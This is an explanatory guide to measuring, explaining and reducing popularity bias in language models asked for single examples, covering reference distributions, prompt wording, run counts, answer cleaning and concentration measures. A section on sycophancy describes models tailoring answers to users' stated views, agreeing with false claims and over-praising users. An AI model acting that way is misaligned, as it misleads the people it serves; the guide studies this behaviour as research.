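# Popularity bias in language models asked for examples: how to measure it, explain it and reduce it

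## What popularity bias means and how it differs from sycophancy

Popularity bias in a language model is a tendency to name well-known items more often than one would expect from a stated comparison. It is clearest when someone asks for one example from a category with many. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent 105 language models the request "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." eight times each, always in a new conversation. Hundreds of trees would have been correct, but 95% of the replies were oak. Hammer made up the same share of replies for tools, and rose made up 92% for flowers. In 28 of the test's 96 such requests, a single answer made up at least 80% of replies. Replies varied more in other categories, such as virtues, where the most common answer, honesty, made up only 23%.

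Oak is the modal answer here, meaning the most frequent answer to a question, and 95% is its modal share. Concentration is how unequally the answers spread over distinct items, regardless of how well known those items are. A model that named the hornbeam every time would be even more concentrated. Identifying popularity bias also requires a measure of how well known each item is and a reference distribution, which is the spread of answers that the model's answers are compared with. The size of the bias depends heavily on the reference. In the norms that Parikh used for comparison, 31% of US undergraduates gave oak as their first tree, so the models exceed the students' share by 64 percentage points. An even spread over 200 trees would give oak only 0.5%, and compared with that, the students also lean heavily towards oak.

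The long tail is the many valid trees that each come up rarely. Researchers often express concentration as an effective number of answers, which is the number of equally common answers that would give the same diversity. Ten answers in equal shares have an effective number of ten, while a set that is 95% oak has an effective number close to one. Some researchers calculate it from entropy and others from summed squared shares. The two methods usually give different results, so reports should state which one they used. The surprisal of a single answer is minus log2 of its probability under a reference distribution, measured in bits. An answer with a probability of one half scores 1 bit, one quarter scores 2, and one in a thousand scores about 10.

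### How a language model picks an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A separate routine then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Because of this random drawing, called sampling, the same request can produce different answers on different runs. If a model gives oak 90%, maple 6% and pine 4%, about ninety of a hundred runs would answer oak.

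A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. The routine raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of oak above 99%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 68%. At 0, the routine always takes the most probable token. A long run of oaks can therefore come from the model's own probabilities or from a low temperature. The tester cannot always find out which, because many services ignore the setting. When Parikh requested temperature 0, 47 of the 105 models still gave answers as varied as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

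The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which developers train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. An item's pretraining exposure is how often it appears in that text. Oak appears more often than hornbeam, so some lean towards oak is unsurprising. A model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, only continues text, so it may well follow "Name a tree" with "Name a flower".

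Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Then, in preference training, the model learns from judgments about which of two replies is better. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which crowd-workers compare replies and a second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that its replies score highly with the preference model. Some developers use judgments from an AI system instead of crowd-workers. Others use direct preference optimization (DPO), which drops the preference model and trains the assistant directly on the compared pairs. Reinforcement learning can also use tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics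 problems.

A model shows mode collapse when it ends up putting most of its probability on one or a few of many valid answers. The running example in *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is a request for a joke about coffee, which produces the same pun about a coffee that got mugged in all five runs. The researchers trace part of the effect to typicality bias, which is raters' preference for familiar, predictable text when quality is equal.

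### Repetition, agreement, fame and error

People who complain that chatbots always give the same answer may mean any of four things: one model repeats the same answer, different models give the same answer, the answers favour famous items, or the answers are wrong. Each can occur without the other three, as a hypothetical test shows. In this test, five models each receive the request "Name a composer" ten times.

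| Imaginary model | Its ten answers | What is present |
|---|---|---|
| A | Louise Farrenc, a little-known French composer, ten times | Repetition |
| B and C | The same ten obscure composers, each named once by B and once by C | Agreement |
| D | Ten different household names, none of which the other models give | A lean towards fame |
| E | Ten different minor poets | Error |

Model D gets a perfect score on a test that only counts distinct answers, even though all ten of its replies name well-known composers. Model A has the opposite problem. Its answer looks original compared with those of other models, but it gives the same answer when asked again.

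The real data contain milder versions. When Parikh asked for a cheese, Claude Fable 5 answered gouda in all eight runs while most models said cheddar, so it repeated itself consistently but agreed little with the others. The models also agreed strongly on an uncommon word. When asked to pick a word, they chose *serendipity* 46% of the time, although it ranks 113th by frequency in ordinary text among the 122 words they produced. Rare answers aren't necessarily better, since Phi-4 gave the rarest answers overall partly by making mistakes, such as *barometer* for a type of weather.

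Repetition and agreement are harder to tell apart in longer replies. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They compared the replies using sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. Replies from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the average between two different models ran from 0.71 to 0.82. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the baseline was replies to unrelated requests, and answers to the same request easily exceed that baseline because they share a subject. They still find some excess similarity with a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. One-word answers avoid this dispute because they can be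 checked for exact matches.

### Where the term comes from

The term comes from research on recommender systems, the software that chooses which films, songs or products a person sees. A few items always get most of the attention, and part of that skew, which *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) calls natural bias, exists before any software acts. The system may then add to it. In *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024) describe a vicious circle. Past behaviour contains more signals about popular items, so the system recommends them more, people see and choose them more, and the next system learns from even more lopsided data. If song A has 60 of the first 100 plays, song B has the other 40, and the service gives A 80 of the next 100 slots, then A will have 140 of 200 plays, or 70%, provided people play what they see.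 Simulations covered in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) show the same pattern. The circle depends on the system recommending popular items at more than their existing share. If the service gave A exactly 60 slots, A's share would stay at 60%. In the formal model in *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021), popularity climbs every round because the model assumes that recommendations are always more popular than the data behind them.

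The first half of this story plausibly applies to language models too, since the text they learn from mentions popular items more often. The second half is less certain. When a chatbot answers "oak", the answer affects later training only if people publish it and developers then collect that text, which is slower and harder to observe than feedback through a log of clicks. Language models are also not necessarily more biased than older systems. On a film-recommendation task, Lichtenberg and colleagues found less popularity bias in a simple recommender built on a language model than in the conventional ones.

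### When a famous answer is the right one

Lichtenberg and colleagues accept that a system recommends popular items more often when those items are more relevant to the user, and they count as bias only the excess over that user's own taste. This definition also suits requests for examples, since for many people who ask for one, the best-known item is the most relevant. A pupil meeting the noble gases for the first time is better off with helium than with xenon, because she has held a helium balloon. A speaker who needs a composer the whole audience will recognise should get Mozart. Parikh similarly does not count surprisal as a merit when there is a right answer or when people themselves agree on one.

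Famous examples are less useful when the person wants to discover something or wants a list that represents a field. Someone looking for films to watch this winter has probably seen *The Godfather*, and someone asking which scientists to invite to a conference may never learn of the ones the model leaves out. What the person wants is often unclear from the wording of the request, and a test that treats every famous answer as a fault will penalise a model for using well-known examples to teach well.

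### Sycophancy and the question to test

Sycophancy means fitting an answer to what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. Popularity bias resembles it because in both cases a model seems to give the answer most likely to please. Whether the two are related depends partly on how broadly sycophancy is defined, and researchers disagree on that, as Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*. Sharma and colleagues use both a narrow sense, in which replies match the user's beliefs rather than the truth, and a broad one, in which a model seeks human approval in unwanted ways. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) has a still narrower scope. It covers agreement with a false claim, as when a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model answers 5, and exaggerated praise of the user, which can accompany a correct answer.

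The usual test for sycophancy changes what the user reveals and keeps the task the same. Sharma and colleagues asked assistants to comment on the same poems, arguments and mathematical solutions with or without a remark such as that the user really liked the piece. The comments were warmer when the user said they liked the piece and colder when they said they didn't.

The clearest way to distinguish popularity bias from sycophancy seems to be a rule proposed in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026). Under this rule, a reply is sycophantic only if the user has given a cue, the reply shifts towards that cue, and the shift reduces the reply's truthfulness, independence or completeness. "Name a tree" contains no opinion about trees, so answering "oak" is not sycophantic, however often a model does it. The paper also counts implied preferences as cues, but a request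 for a tree should not be taken to imply a wish for a familiar one. If every request implied such a wish, the requirement for a cue would exclude nothing.

Popularity bias and sycophancy may both come from training on human preferences. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared, and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply they preferred. Zhang and colleagues argue that people also prefer familiar text. If both are right, the same training rewards agreement with the user and familiarity in general. Even then, a sycophantic reply suits the person in the conversation, while a familiar one suits the average rater and can bore the person who asked.

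The connection is therefore a testable hypothesis. It gains support if raters prefer the more famous of two equally correct examples, if the bias towards famous items grows during preference training in particular, and if more sycophantic models also name famous items more often. It loses support if the bias is already at full strength before preference training begins. Parikh's finding that models' answers converge most during supervised fine-tuning is early evidence of this kind. The hypothesis also loses support if a training change reduces sycophancy but famous answers remain just as common.

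A separate experiment can show whether a model's choice of example responds to the user. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's estimates when nobody has given an opinion, when an unnamed third party has, and when the user has. To apply this to composers, researchers would make the request on its own, after "Someone thinks Salieri is the greatest composer", and after "I think Salieri is the greatest composer". The third-party version is a control, since any mention of Salieri is likely to make the model name him more often. If his share rises from zero to 10% after the third party's opinion and to 30% after the user's, the extra 20 points are due to the opinion being the user's. That may understate the effect because, as Atwell and colleagues note, quoting a third party can itself hint at what the user thinks. The opinion also has to be one that should not change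 the answer. A user who mentions knowing all the famous composers has given useful information, and a model that then names Farrenc is being helpful.

Some of what looks like deference to the user is uncertainty. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, repeatedly asked seven models multiple-choice questions, then suggested a different answer and counted how often each model switched. On economics questions, models switched 10% of the time on average where they had given the same answer in every trial run, and 38% where their answers had varied. Requests for examples also differ in how much the answers vary. Nearly every run gives oak when the request is for a tree, while requests for a virtue get a wide range of answers. A tester needs to know how much the answers vary without an opinion in the prompt before adding one.

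## Designing the test: the comparison, the questions and the sample

A tester should choose the reference distribution before collecting any answers, because different choices can lead to opposite conclusions from the same replies. The main candidates are an even spread over the valid items, the answers people give, real-world use, merit, and the individual user's taste.

### Choosing the reference distribution

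Comparing a model's answers with an even spread requires no data about people, and it is clearly right when the options are interchangeable. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, wrote 200 tasks of this kind, half of them with images, and ran each one 50 times on seven models. A fair coin lands heads half the time, so GPT 5.1 is biased when it answers heads in 84% of its English runs. The comparison is harder to make for trees because the result depends on how many the tester lists. Oak's 95% is 190 times its even share of a list of 200 valid trees, but 1,900 times its even share of a list of 2,000, although the model's answers are the same. Hardly anyone who asks for a tree wants every species to be equally likely, either.

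Human answers avoid this problem because people supply both the list and the weights. The norms that Parikh used in the census come from US undergraduates around 2004. The two procedures only roughly match, because the students wrote down as many examples as they could and Parikh kept the first, whereas the models gave a single word. The choice of population can matter even more. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States. The models named it in 2 of 820 answers and spread the rest over Japan, France, Canada and others. Compared with these students, the models avoid the obvious country, but a comparison with Japanese students might well make the models look biased towards Japan. People also favour famous items, so a model can match them perfectly and still rarely name items from the long tail.

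The model's answers can be compared with real-world use, measured by sales, visits or plays. By this standard, a brand with 30% of running-shoe sales should get 30% of the answers. The comparison separates the skew the model adds from the skew already in the market, which makes it attractive for products. But it treats the current market as the right one, so a new brand with no sales should get no mentions. It is also an odd standard for advice, since a good shop assistant doesn't recommend shoes in proportion to each brand's sales.

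Many critics of popularity bias have merit in mind. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) say that a fair system would judge a product regardless of how prominent its maker is, but that established brands often do have better quality control and more satisfied customers. Their criterion is that two products with the same description should get the same rank, whatever the brand name. This works for insurance policies and suitcases, but composers have no equivalent description, so a tester who ranks Farrenc against Mozart is mostly adding an opinion.

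Finally, the reference can be the user's own history. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) covers two such measures. Popularity lift is the average normalised gap in popularity between what a system recommends to a user and what that user has consumed. User popularity deviation sorts items into low, medium and high popularity and compares how the recommendations and the history are spread over the three groups. Both measures treat recommending chart hits to someone who plays only chart hits as fair. The second misses any shift within a group, for example from fairly famous songs to the most famous ones. Both need a history, which a one-off request to a chatbot often lacks, and earlier recommendations may have shaped that history.

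To see how much the choice matters, suppose a model recommends a running shoe 100 times and names the market leader 40 times. The reference figures in this table are invented.

| Reference | Leader's expected share | Verdict on 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread over 20 brands | 5% | Strong bias towards the leader |
| First brand that people name | 60% | Lean away from the leader |
| Share of sales | 40% | No bias |
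| Merit, if five brands tie for best in a blind test | 20% | Bias towards the leader |
| History of a runner who bought the leader's shoes nine times out of ten | 90% | Strong lean away from the leader |

All of these verdicts are valid, and the right reference depends on the complaint being tested. If small manufacturers say that chatbots drive customers away from them, sales and merit are the relevant comparisons. If readers say that a chatbot is duller than a person, the tester needs human answers for comparison. It is often worth reporting results against two references, as long as the tester picks both in advance and doesn't select the more damning one afterwards.

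The surprisal scores in Parikh's census use another reference, the pooled answers of all the other models, so they measure conformity. If every model switched from oak to hornbeam, the scores would stay the same even though the bias towards a famous tree had disappeared.

### One answer, a list or stated probabilities

The form of the question can change the result as much as the reference does. Depending on how the question is asked, a tester could report extreme mode collapse or a fairly broad spread for the same model and scenario. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of a traveller, a departure airport and a list of 300 US airports to choose from. In a pilot with Llama-3.3-70B and a departure from Indianapolis, they asked for a single destination in 300 separate calls. At a temperature of 0.2, every reply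 was Chicago O'Hare. At 1.0, 97% were O'Hare and the rest were Chicago's other airport, Midway. They then asked the same model to state a probability for each airport. One call produced about 35 destinations, and the top five received only about half of the probability.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same gap in a setting where the correct distribution was known. They told GPT-4o to produce A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it produced A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. They measured the error as total variation distance, which is the fraction of answers that would have to change to match the target. Over five tasks, the average error was 0.52 when each call asked for one answer and 0.03 when a single call asked for a list of examples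 or for probabilities.

Stated probabilities have a smaller advantage when the prompt doesn't give the distribution. Jang and colleagues also tested 100 US opinion-survey questions. The stated probabilities differed from the real responses by 0.22, compared with 0.46 for answers collected one at a time from simulated respondents.

Stated probabilities therefore help show what a model knows about a distribution, but they are a poor guide to what users receive. A travel site that shows each visitor one suggestion will send nearly everyone to O'Hare, whatever probabilities the model can write out. The airport test also gave the model a list of 300 names. Huang and colleagues checked that the order of the list wasn't driving the results, and O'Hare stayed in the top five through all 15 shuffles. But the model didn't have to recall any of the names, and a tester who prints a similar list of composers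 has already decided which obscure ones can appear.

Huang and colleagues do not compare the models' distributions with real travellers' choices. They argue that in many settings where people want such estimates, such as hypothetical populations, no true distribution exists. That is a reasonable defence of studying consistency, but without the comparison, the airport results show concentration and can't by themselves show popularity bias.

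Asking for a list reaches much further into the long tail than asking for one example, but the shares of names in lists are not comparable with shares from single answers. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), one answer from the model Llama 8B covered 6% of the valid answers to a set of simple questions, up to ten answers covered 48%, and up to a hundred covered 92%. A model rarely repeats a name within a list, so Mozart makes up only 10% of the names even if he appears in every list of ten composers. The same model might name him in 90% of single replies. For lists, it is better to report the fraction that include him and his usual position.

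A ranked top ten adds information about preference, provided the prompt gives the criterion for ranking. A model asked to rank the ten most famous composers is following the instruction when it puts Mozart first. A bias towards fame can show up when the prompt asks for a ranking by quality or by suitability for a beginner.

The verb in the request also affects which brand a model gives. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) asked 102 models about 42 brand categories, using several versions of each request. The table shows in how many categories the models' most common answer differed from the one they gave when asked to "name" a brand.

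| Request | Categories with a different top brand |
|---|---|
| "Choose" | 6 of 42 |
| "Recommend" | 16 of 42 |
| "Recommend", then "Which one would you pick?" | 26 of 42 |

A test that asks models to name a brand can't show whether chatbots steer shoppers towards market leaders, because models may recommend a different brand from the one they name. They name Nike as a running-shoe brand but recommend Brooks, and they name Chrome as a browser but recommend Firefox. In the two-step version, the brand a model had named on its own still appeared in 83% of its recommendation lists but was the final pick only 31% of the time.

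Recommendations still show popularity bias. Monaco and colleagues put realistic shopping questions in Italian to three search-capable systems, which cited the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand in the sample. The two results are compatible. Brooks is less famous than Nike but far more famous than most companies that make running shoes, and a model can switch from Nike to Brooks without mentioning those other companies.

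### How wording changes the answer

Even near-synonyms can produce different levels of concentration. When Parikh asked for "a gemstone", diamond made up 30% of answers, sapphire 27%, ruby 21% and emerald 14%. Asked for "a precious stone" instead, 44 of the models answered diamond 88% of the time. The human norms use "a precious stone", so a tester who compared them with models' answers to "a gemstone" would have concluded that models' answers are unusually varied.

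Limiting the length of the reply can also change the answers. With the instruction to use one word, Picasso made up 59% of the answers for a painter. Without it, the most common first answer was Vincent van Gogh, whose name takes three words. The limit made little difference for trees, where oak made up 94% of the answers with the instruction and 95% without. It matters mainly for names, which is a problem because popularity bias has the most serious consequences when the examples are people, films or companies. A safer instruction for those categories is "Reply with the name only", which Parikh used in the brand study.

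Asking for something unusual doesn't produce an even spread either. On an earlier panel of 44 models, "Name an unusual fruit" raised the number of different fruits from 4 to 12, but 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan.

Software often asks models to reply in a data format such as JSON, which a program can read. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, repeated 31 of the census questions and told the models to reply only in JSON. For "Pick a word", the share of *serendipity* rose from 41% to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, so the format mainly made the leading answers more common. Individual models sometimes changed completely: when asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 never answered cerulean in 20 ordinary runs but always did in 20 JSON runs.

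Testers who request JSON for convenience can get a misleading picture of what people see in a chat window. To measure that, they should collect ordinary replies and extract the answers afterwards, even though this takes more work. JSON is the right choice for testing a product whose software requests it.

### Running the test under the right conditions

Each run should start a new conversation. If a tester asks for a tree five times in one chat, the earlier answers become part of the model's input for the later ones, so the five answers are not independent draws. Saved memories and earlier chats on the same account can cause the same problem. Huang and colleagues made every request a separate call with no shared history, and Parikh's census also left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer can place before a conversation. A chatbot on a company's website usually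 has such instructions, so a test of that product should keep them.

Asking each question in several wordings protects against accidents like the gemstone. Matthews and Hamilton (2026) went furthest in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, where they had models write 70,680 different requests for poems so that no single wording could shape the results. Smaller tests can use five or ten versions, but the tester then has to treat the wording as a source of uncertainty, because a thousand replies to one question give a precise estimate for that question and very little information about the next one. Monaco and colleagues do this by resampling whole questions, with all their answers, when they calculate margins of error.

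Prompt language is worth testing separately. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) reports a test that separately varied the language of a commercial question and the user's apparent location. The model mostly named global suppliers when asked in English, but it named a local supplier in every run when asked in the local language. Language also affects choices with no cultural content. When Zheng and colleagues asked for a coin toss, Qwen 3.6 Plus answered heads 32% of the time in English and 74% of the time in Chinese. A test that uses only English prompts therefore supports claims only about the model's behavior in English.

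Testers also need to check whether a model with web search available actually used it. Monaco and colleagues ran every question with search available and with search off, and search did not reduce the lean towards popular brands. With search available, GPT-5.5 searched in 98% of calls and Perplexity's Sonar in all of them, but Gemini 3.6 Flash searched in 44%. In a smaller check by Parikh, Claude Opus 5.5 had web search for all 42 brand questions and never used it. An average over "search on" runs can therefore include many answers from memory. Where the service provides a log, the tester should separate the runs that searched from those that didn't, bearing in mind that a model may search mainly on questions that are hard for it.

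Temperature is an unreliable control. In the census, 47 of 105 models ignored a request for temperature 0, and some other models openly reject the setting. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) had to omit it for Claude Sonnet 5, which does not accept it. Anyone who plans to hold temperature constant should first test whether it works by asking a question with varied answers, such as "Name a virtue", at a low and a high setting. "Name a tree" is unsuitable because most models answer oak at any temperature.

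Where the setting does work, it can change how conventional a model appears. Parikh found that WizardLM-2, one of the most unconventional models at temperature 1, became the most conventional at temperature 0, with its average surprisal falling from 3.04 bits to 0.94. But high temperatures don't reliably restore variety. In some of the tasks that Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, the preferred answer was so much more likely than the alternative that a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the service allows at most 2.

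Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and services often turn this on by default. Parikh compared 25 models that allow either setting. Average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the default settings and 2.10 bits with reasoning off, and 22 of the 25 models gave more conventional answers with the default. The gap of 0.56 bits means that the default answers were typically about one and a half times as common among other models as the answers given with reasoning off. A test of what users get should use the default settings. A tester comparing two models should also run both without reasoning if possible, because a difference in settings can look like a difference in training.

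### How many runs are enough

If an answer has probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent, the chance that it never appears in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, an answer with a probability of 5% has a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of never appearing in eight runs.

| True probability of the answer | Missed in 8 runs | Missed in 50 runs | Missed in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
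| 5% | 66% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 92% | 61% | 37% |

With eight runs per model, a tester will usually see a dominant answer but miss most of the rare ones. To have a 95% chance of seeing an answer at least once, a tester needs 59 runs if its probability is 5% and 299 runs if its probability is 1%. A name's absence from a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the model rarely gives it. A composer whom a model names 31% of the time will be absent from about 5% of eight-run samples.

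Small samples can also make a model's answers look less varied than they are. A model that answers gouda 69% of the time will still produce eight goudas in a row in about 5% of tests, and someone who tests 96 categories can run into several such streaks. More runs can show whether a streak was due to chance. In the study of structured output, Parikh reran 144 cases in which a model had repeatedly given an unusual answer over four runs, this time with 20 runs each. The median probability of the unusual answer was 90%, so most of these streaks reflected a real tendency.

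Pooling answers from many models makes estimates more precise for the group but not for any single model. The census has about 840 answers per category, enough to detect any answer that models in general give 1% of the time, but only eight of those answers come from each model. Pooling also hides whether the variety is within models or between them. If half the pooled answers are oak and half are maple, every model could be giving each answer half the time, or half the models could always say oak and the other half always say maple.

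In the airport study, the first call to Llama-3.3-70B for departures from Indianapolis gave some probability to 19 destinations, and the total rose to 32 after 20 calls. With the smaller Llama 8B, the total rose from 29 to 100 and was still growing at the sixteenth call. The leading destinations were much steadier. Across four departure airports, about half of the pairs of calls to the 70B model gave exactly the same top five. A handful of calls is enough to identify the favourites here, but any count of the different items a model can produce depends on how many calls the tester makes.

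A large sample can reveal rare outputs that a small one would probably miss. Matthews and Hamilton collected 1.1 million poems from 16 models, or about 70,000 from each. Every model used the word *light* in more than 40% of its poems, and the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of all rhymes. Yet each model also rhymed between 3,794 and 6,929 different words. A rhyme that occurs in one poem out of 5,000 has a 2% chance of appearing in a sample of 100 poems, but would appear about 14 times in 70,000.

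They conclude that the models are "lazy" rather than incapable, and for vocabulary that seems right. Two features of the design limit how far this conclusion applies to requests for examples. The prompts covered 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects, so some of the variety comes from the requests, and 70,000 repetitions of one prompt would probably produce fewer different rhymes. Also, a rhyme that appears once in 5,000 poems shows that the model can produce it, but a person who asks for one poem will almost certainly get the common ones. In a test of popularity bias, the small sample gives a fair picture of what one user sees, and the large one shows whether the model can produce less common examples that better prompts might elicit.

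### Cleaning the answers

Some of the rarest words in the million poems were errors. "Unwavsystem" came from a model that had apparently inserted "system" where "unwav'ring" needs an apostrophe, and "eting" was half of a hyphenated "fleeting". Because each error like this is unique, they collect among the rarest words, and the model that makes the most of them looks the most original unless the tester removes them.

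The most common task is merging different names for the same item. Parikh's census program lowercases every reply, removes punctuation, keeps only the last word and merges plurals with singulars. It then uses a hand-checked table to join variants such as "T-rex" and "tyrannosaurus". Keeping only the last word correctly reduces "A common colour is blue" to "blue", but it is risky for people's names because it would merge Johann Strauss with Richard Strauss. For names, it is better to match each reply to an entry in a database such as Wikidata, which gives every person a separate identifier, and to check ambiguous cases by hand.

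When testing brands, a tester has to decide what counts as one item, such as whether a Pixel phone counts as "Google", and apply that decision consistently. Monaco and colleagues used a language model to extract brand names from long replies, merged the variants by hand, and found 96% of the extracted names correct in a check of 30 answers. They then kept only brands that at least one system had mentioned five or more times. This filter removes stray errors and is sensible for estimating how mentions rise with popularity, but it also removes genuine rare answers, so the filtered data would be unsuitable for measuring the long tail.

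Invented items need a separate category. A made-up composer has no recordings and no encyclopedia entry, so he would otherwise count as an extremely obscure choice and hide a bias towards famous composers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether recommended items existed in the catalogue the model was supposed to draw on. About 51% of recommended Amazon products were missing from it, compared with 11% of Yelp businesses and 1% of films. Some of the missing products may be real ones that the catalogue lacked. The automatic matching also had an error rate of 2% for films and 22% for Amazon products, mostly on items that come in numbered versions or several sizes.

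Placeholders cause a similar problem. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) asked models for scholars' co-authors. Some replies told the user to consult Google Scholar, others contained a stock name like "Jane M. Smith", and one listed names as a guess at what a search might find. A simple program would record all of those names as little-known researchers. In the JSON test, Parikh had to remove replies that copied the template, such as "[city]" for a city. When told to use CSV, another data format, one model, Granite, complied only about 1% of the time. Before correction, this made its answers look 1.49 bits more unusual than they were.

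Refusals and evasions should be reported separately. They were negligible among the poems, at 0.03%, but 17% of replies to the two-step brand questions were refusals, lists or questions back to the user. Dropping them can shift the result if models evade more often when no answer is an obvious favourite. The tester can still calculate the range of possible shares. If a brand has 50% of the usable answers and 17% of replies are unusable, its share of all replies would lie between 41.5% and 58.5%, depending on what the model would have picked in the rest.

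Different versions of a name within a list, such as "Mozart" and "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart", should count as one composer. Answers repeated across separate runs should be kept, because they show how concentrated the model's choices are, and a script that removes duplicate rows would erase that evidence. The exception is a technical copy, as when a program retries a failed call and saves the same reply twice. Giving every reply a run number makes these copies easy to distinguish from real repeats.

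It helps to keep the raw replies and calculate results both before and after cleaning. The table of spelling variants in Parikh's census left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.999 between the old and new scores on the original 31 questions. Missed variants affect counts of distinct answers more than rankings, because each alias the tester misses adds a false item to the long tail.

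## Measuring how concentrated the answers are

After cleaning the answers, the tester has a count for each item a model named. Suppose three models each answer "Name a composer" 100 times. Model A answers Mozart 60 times, Bach 20, Beethoven 10, and Chopin and Haydn 5 times each. Model B gives the same five names 20 times each. Model C answers Mozart 60 times and gives 40 other composers once each. The tester's catalogue lists 50 composers, including all those the models named. In the table, *p* is an item's share of the answers and Σ means the sum over all items.

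| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal share | Largest *p* | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Distinct answers | Number of items with *p* above 0 | 5 | 5 | 41 |
| Coverage | Distinct answers ÷ catalogue size | 10% | 10% | 82% |
| Summed squared shares | Σ*p*² | 0.415 | 0.200 | 0.364 |
| Entropy, in bits | −Σ *p* log₂ *p* | 1.67 | 2.32 | 3.10 |
| Effective number (squares) | 1 ÷ Σ*p*² | 2.4 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
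| Effective number (entropy) | 2 to the power of the entropy | 3.2 | 5.0 | 8.6 |
| Gini coefficient, named composers only | Given below | 0.50 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Gini coefficient, whole catalogue | Given below | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

Model B is the most varied by modal share and summed squares, while model C is the most varied by entropy and coverage. The right measure therefore depends on the complaint being tested, as does the right reference distribution.

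### Shares and counts

Modal share, the fraction of users who get the most common answer, is the easiest measure to explain. It doesn't reflect how the other answers are distributed, so A and C tie at 0.60 although C names eight times as many composers.

The number of distinct answers doesn't reflect how often each one occurs, so A and B tie. It also grows with the number of runs. Ten runs of Model A would produce only 3.3 of its five composers on average, so comparing distinct counts is fair only if each model has the same number of runs.

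Coverage is the number of distinct answers divided by the number of answers the model could have named. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*, point out that it still ignores how often each answer appears, and that the best score may be out of reach. For example, 100 responses that each name one composer can cover at most 5% of a catalogue of 2,000.

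The size of the catalogue is partly a matter of judgement. RISM, an international database of musical sources, has records for 48,524 composers. With RISM as the catalogue, Model A covers 0.01% instead of 10%. Even RISM is incomplete, and Moss, Hajič and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Rest is Silence* that the full number is at least 78,432. A shorter catalogue of composers who might appear in a sensible answer is more useful, provided the tester chooses it before seeing the results.

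### Summed squares, entropy and effective numbers

The sum of the squared shares is the probability that two users who ask the same model get the same answer. With Model A, both get Mozart with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, both get Bach with probability 0.04, and so on, for a total of 0.415. For users of two different models, the tester multiplies the two models' shares of each item and adds the products, which gives 0.20 for A and B. Ecologists call the sum of squares Simpson concentration, and economists call it the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and often multiply it by 10,000. The measure barely reflects the long tail, because squaring makes small shares tiny. C's 40 rare composers together contribute only 0.004 to its total of 0.364.

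Entropy is the average surprisal of a model's answers under the model's own distribution. In Model A, Mozart has a surprisal of 0.74 bits and Haydn 4.32 bits, and the average over all composers, weighted by their shares, is 1.67 bits. Rare answers count for much more in this measure. In Model C, the 40 rare composers contribute 2.66 of the 3.10 bits. Entropy therefore measures the long tail better, but it is also more sensitive to misspellings and other errors.

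Entropy can mislead readers who treat it as an amount of variety. Eight equally common answers have an entropy of 3 bits and sixteen have 4, so doubling the variety increases entropy by only a third. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy in bits converts it to an effective number of answers, which is 8 in the first case and 16 in the second. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) applies effective numbers, which ecologists use to count species, to AI-generated images of places.

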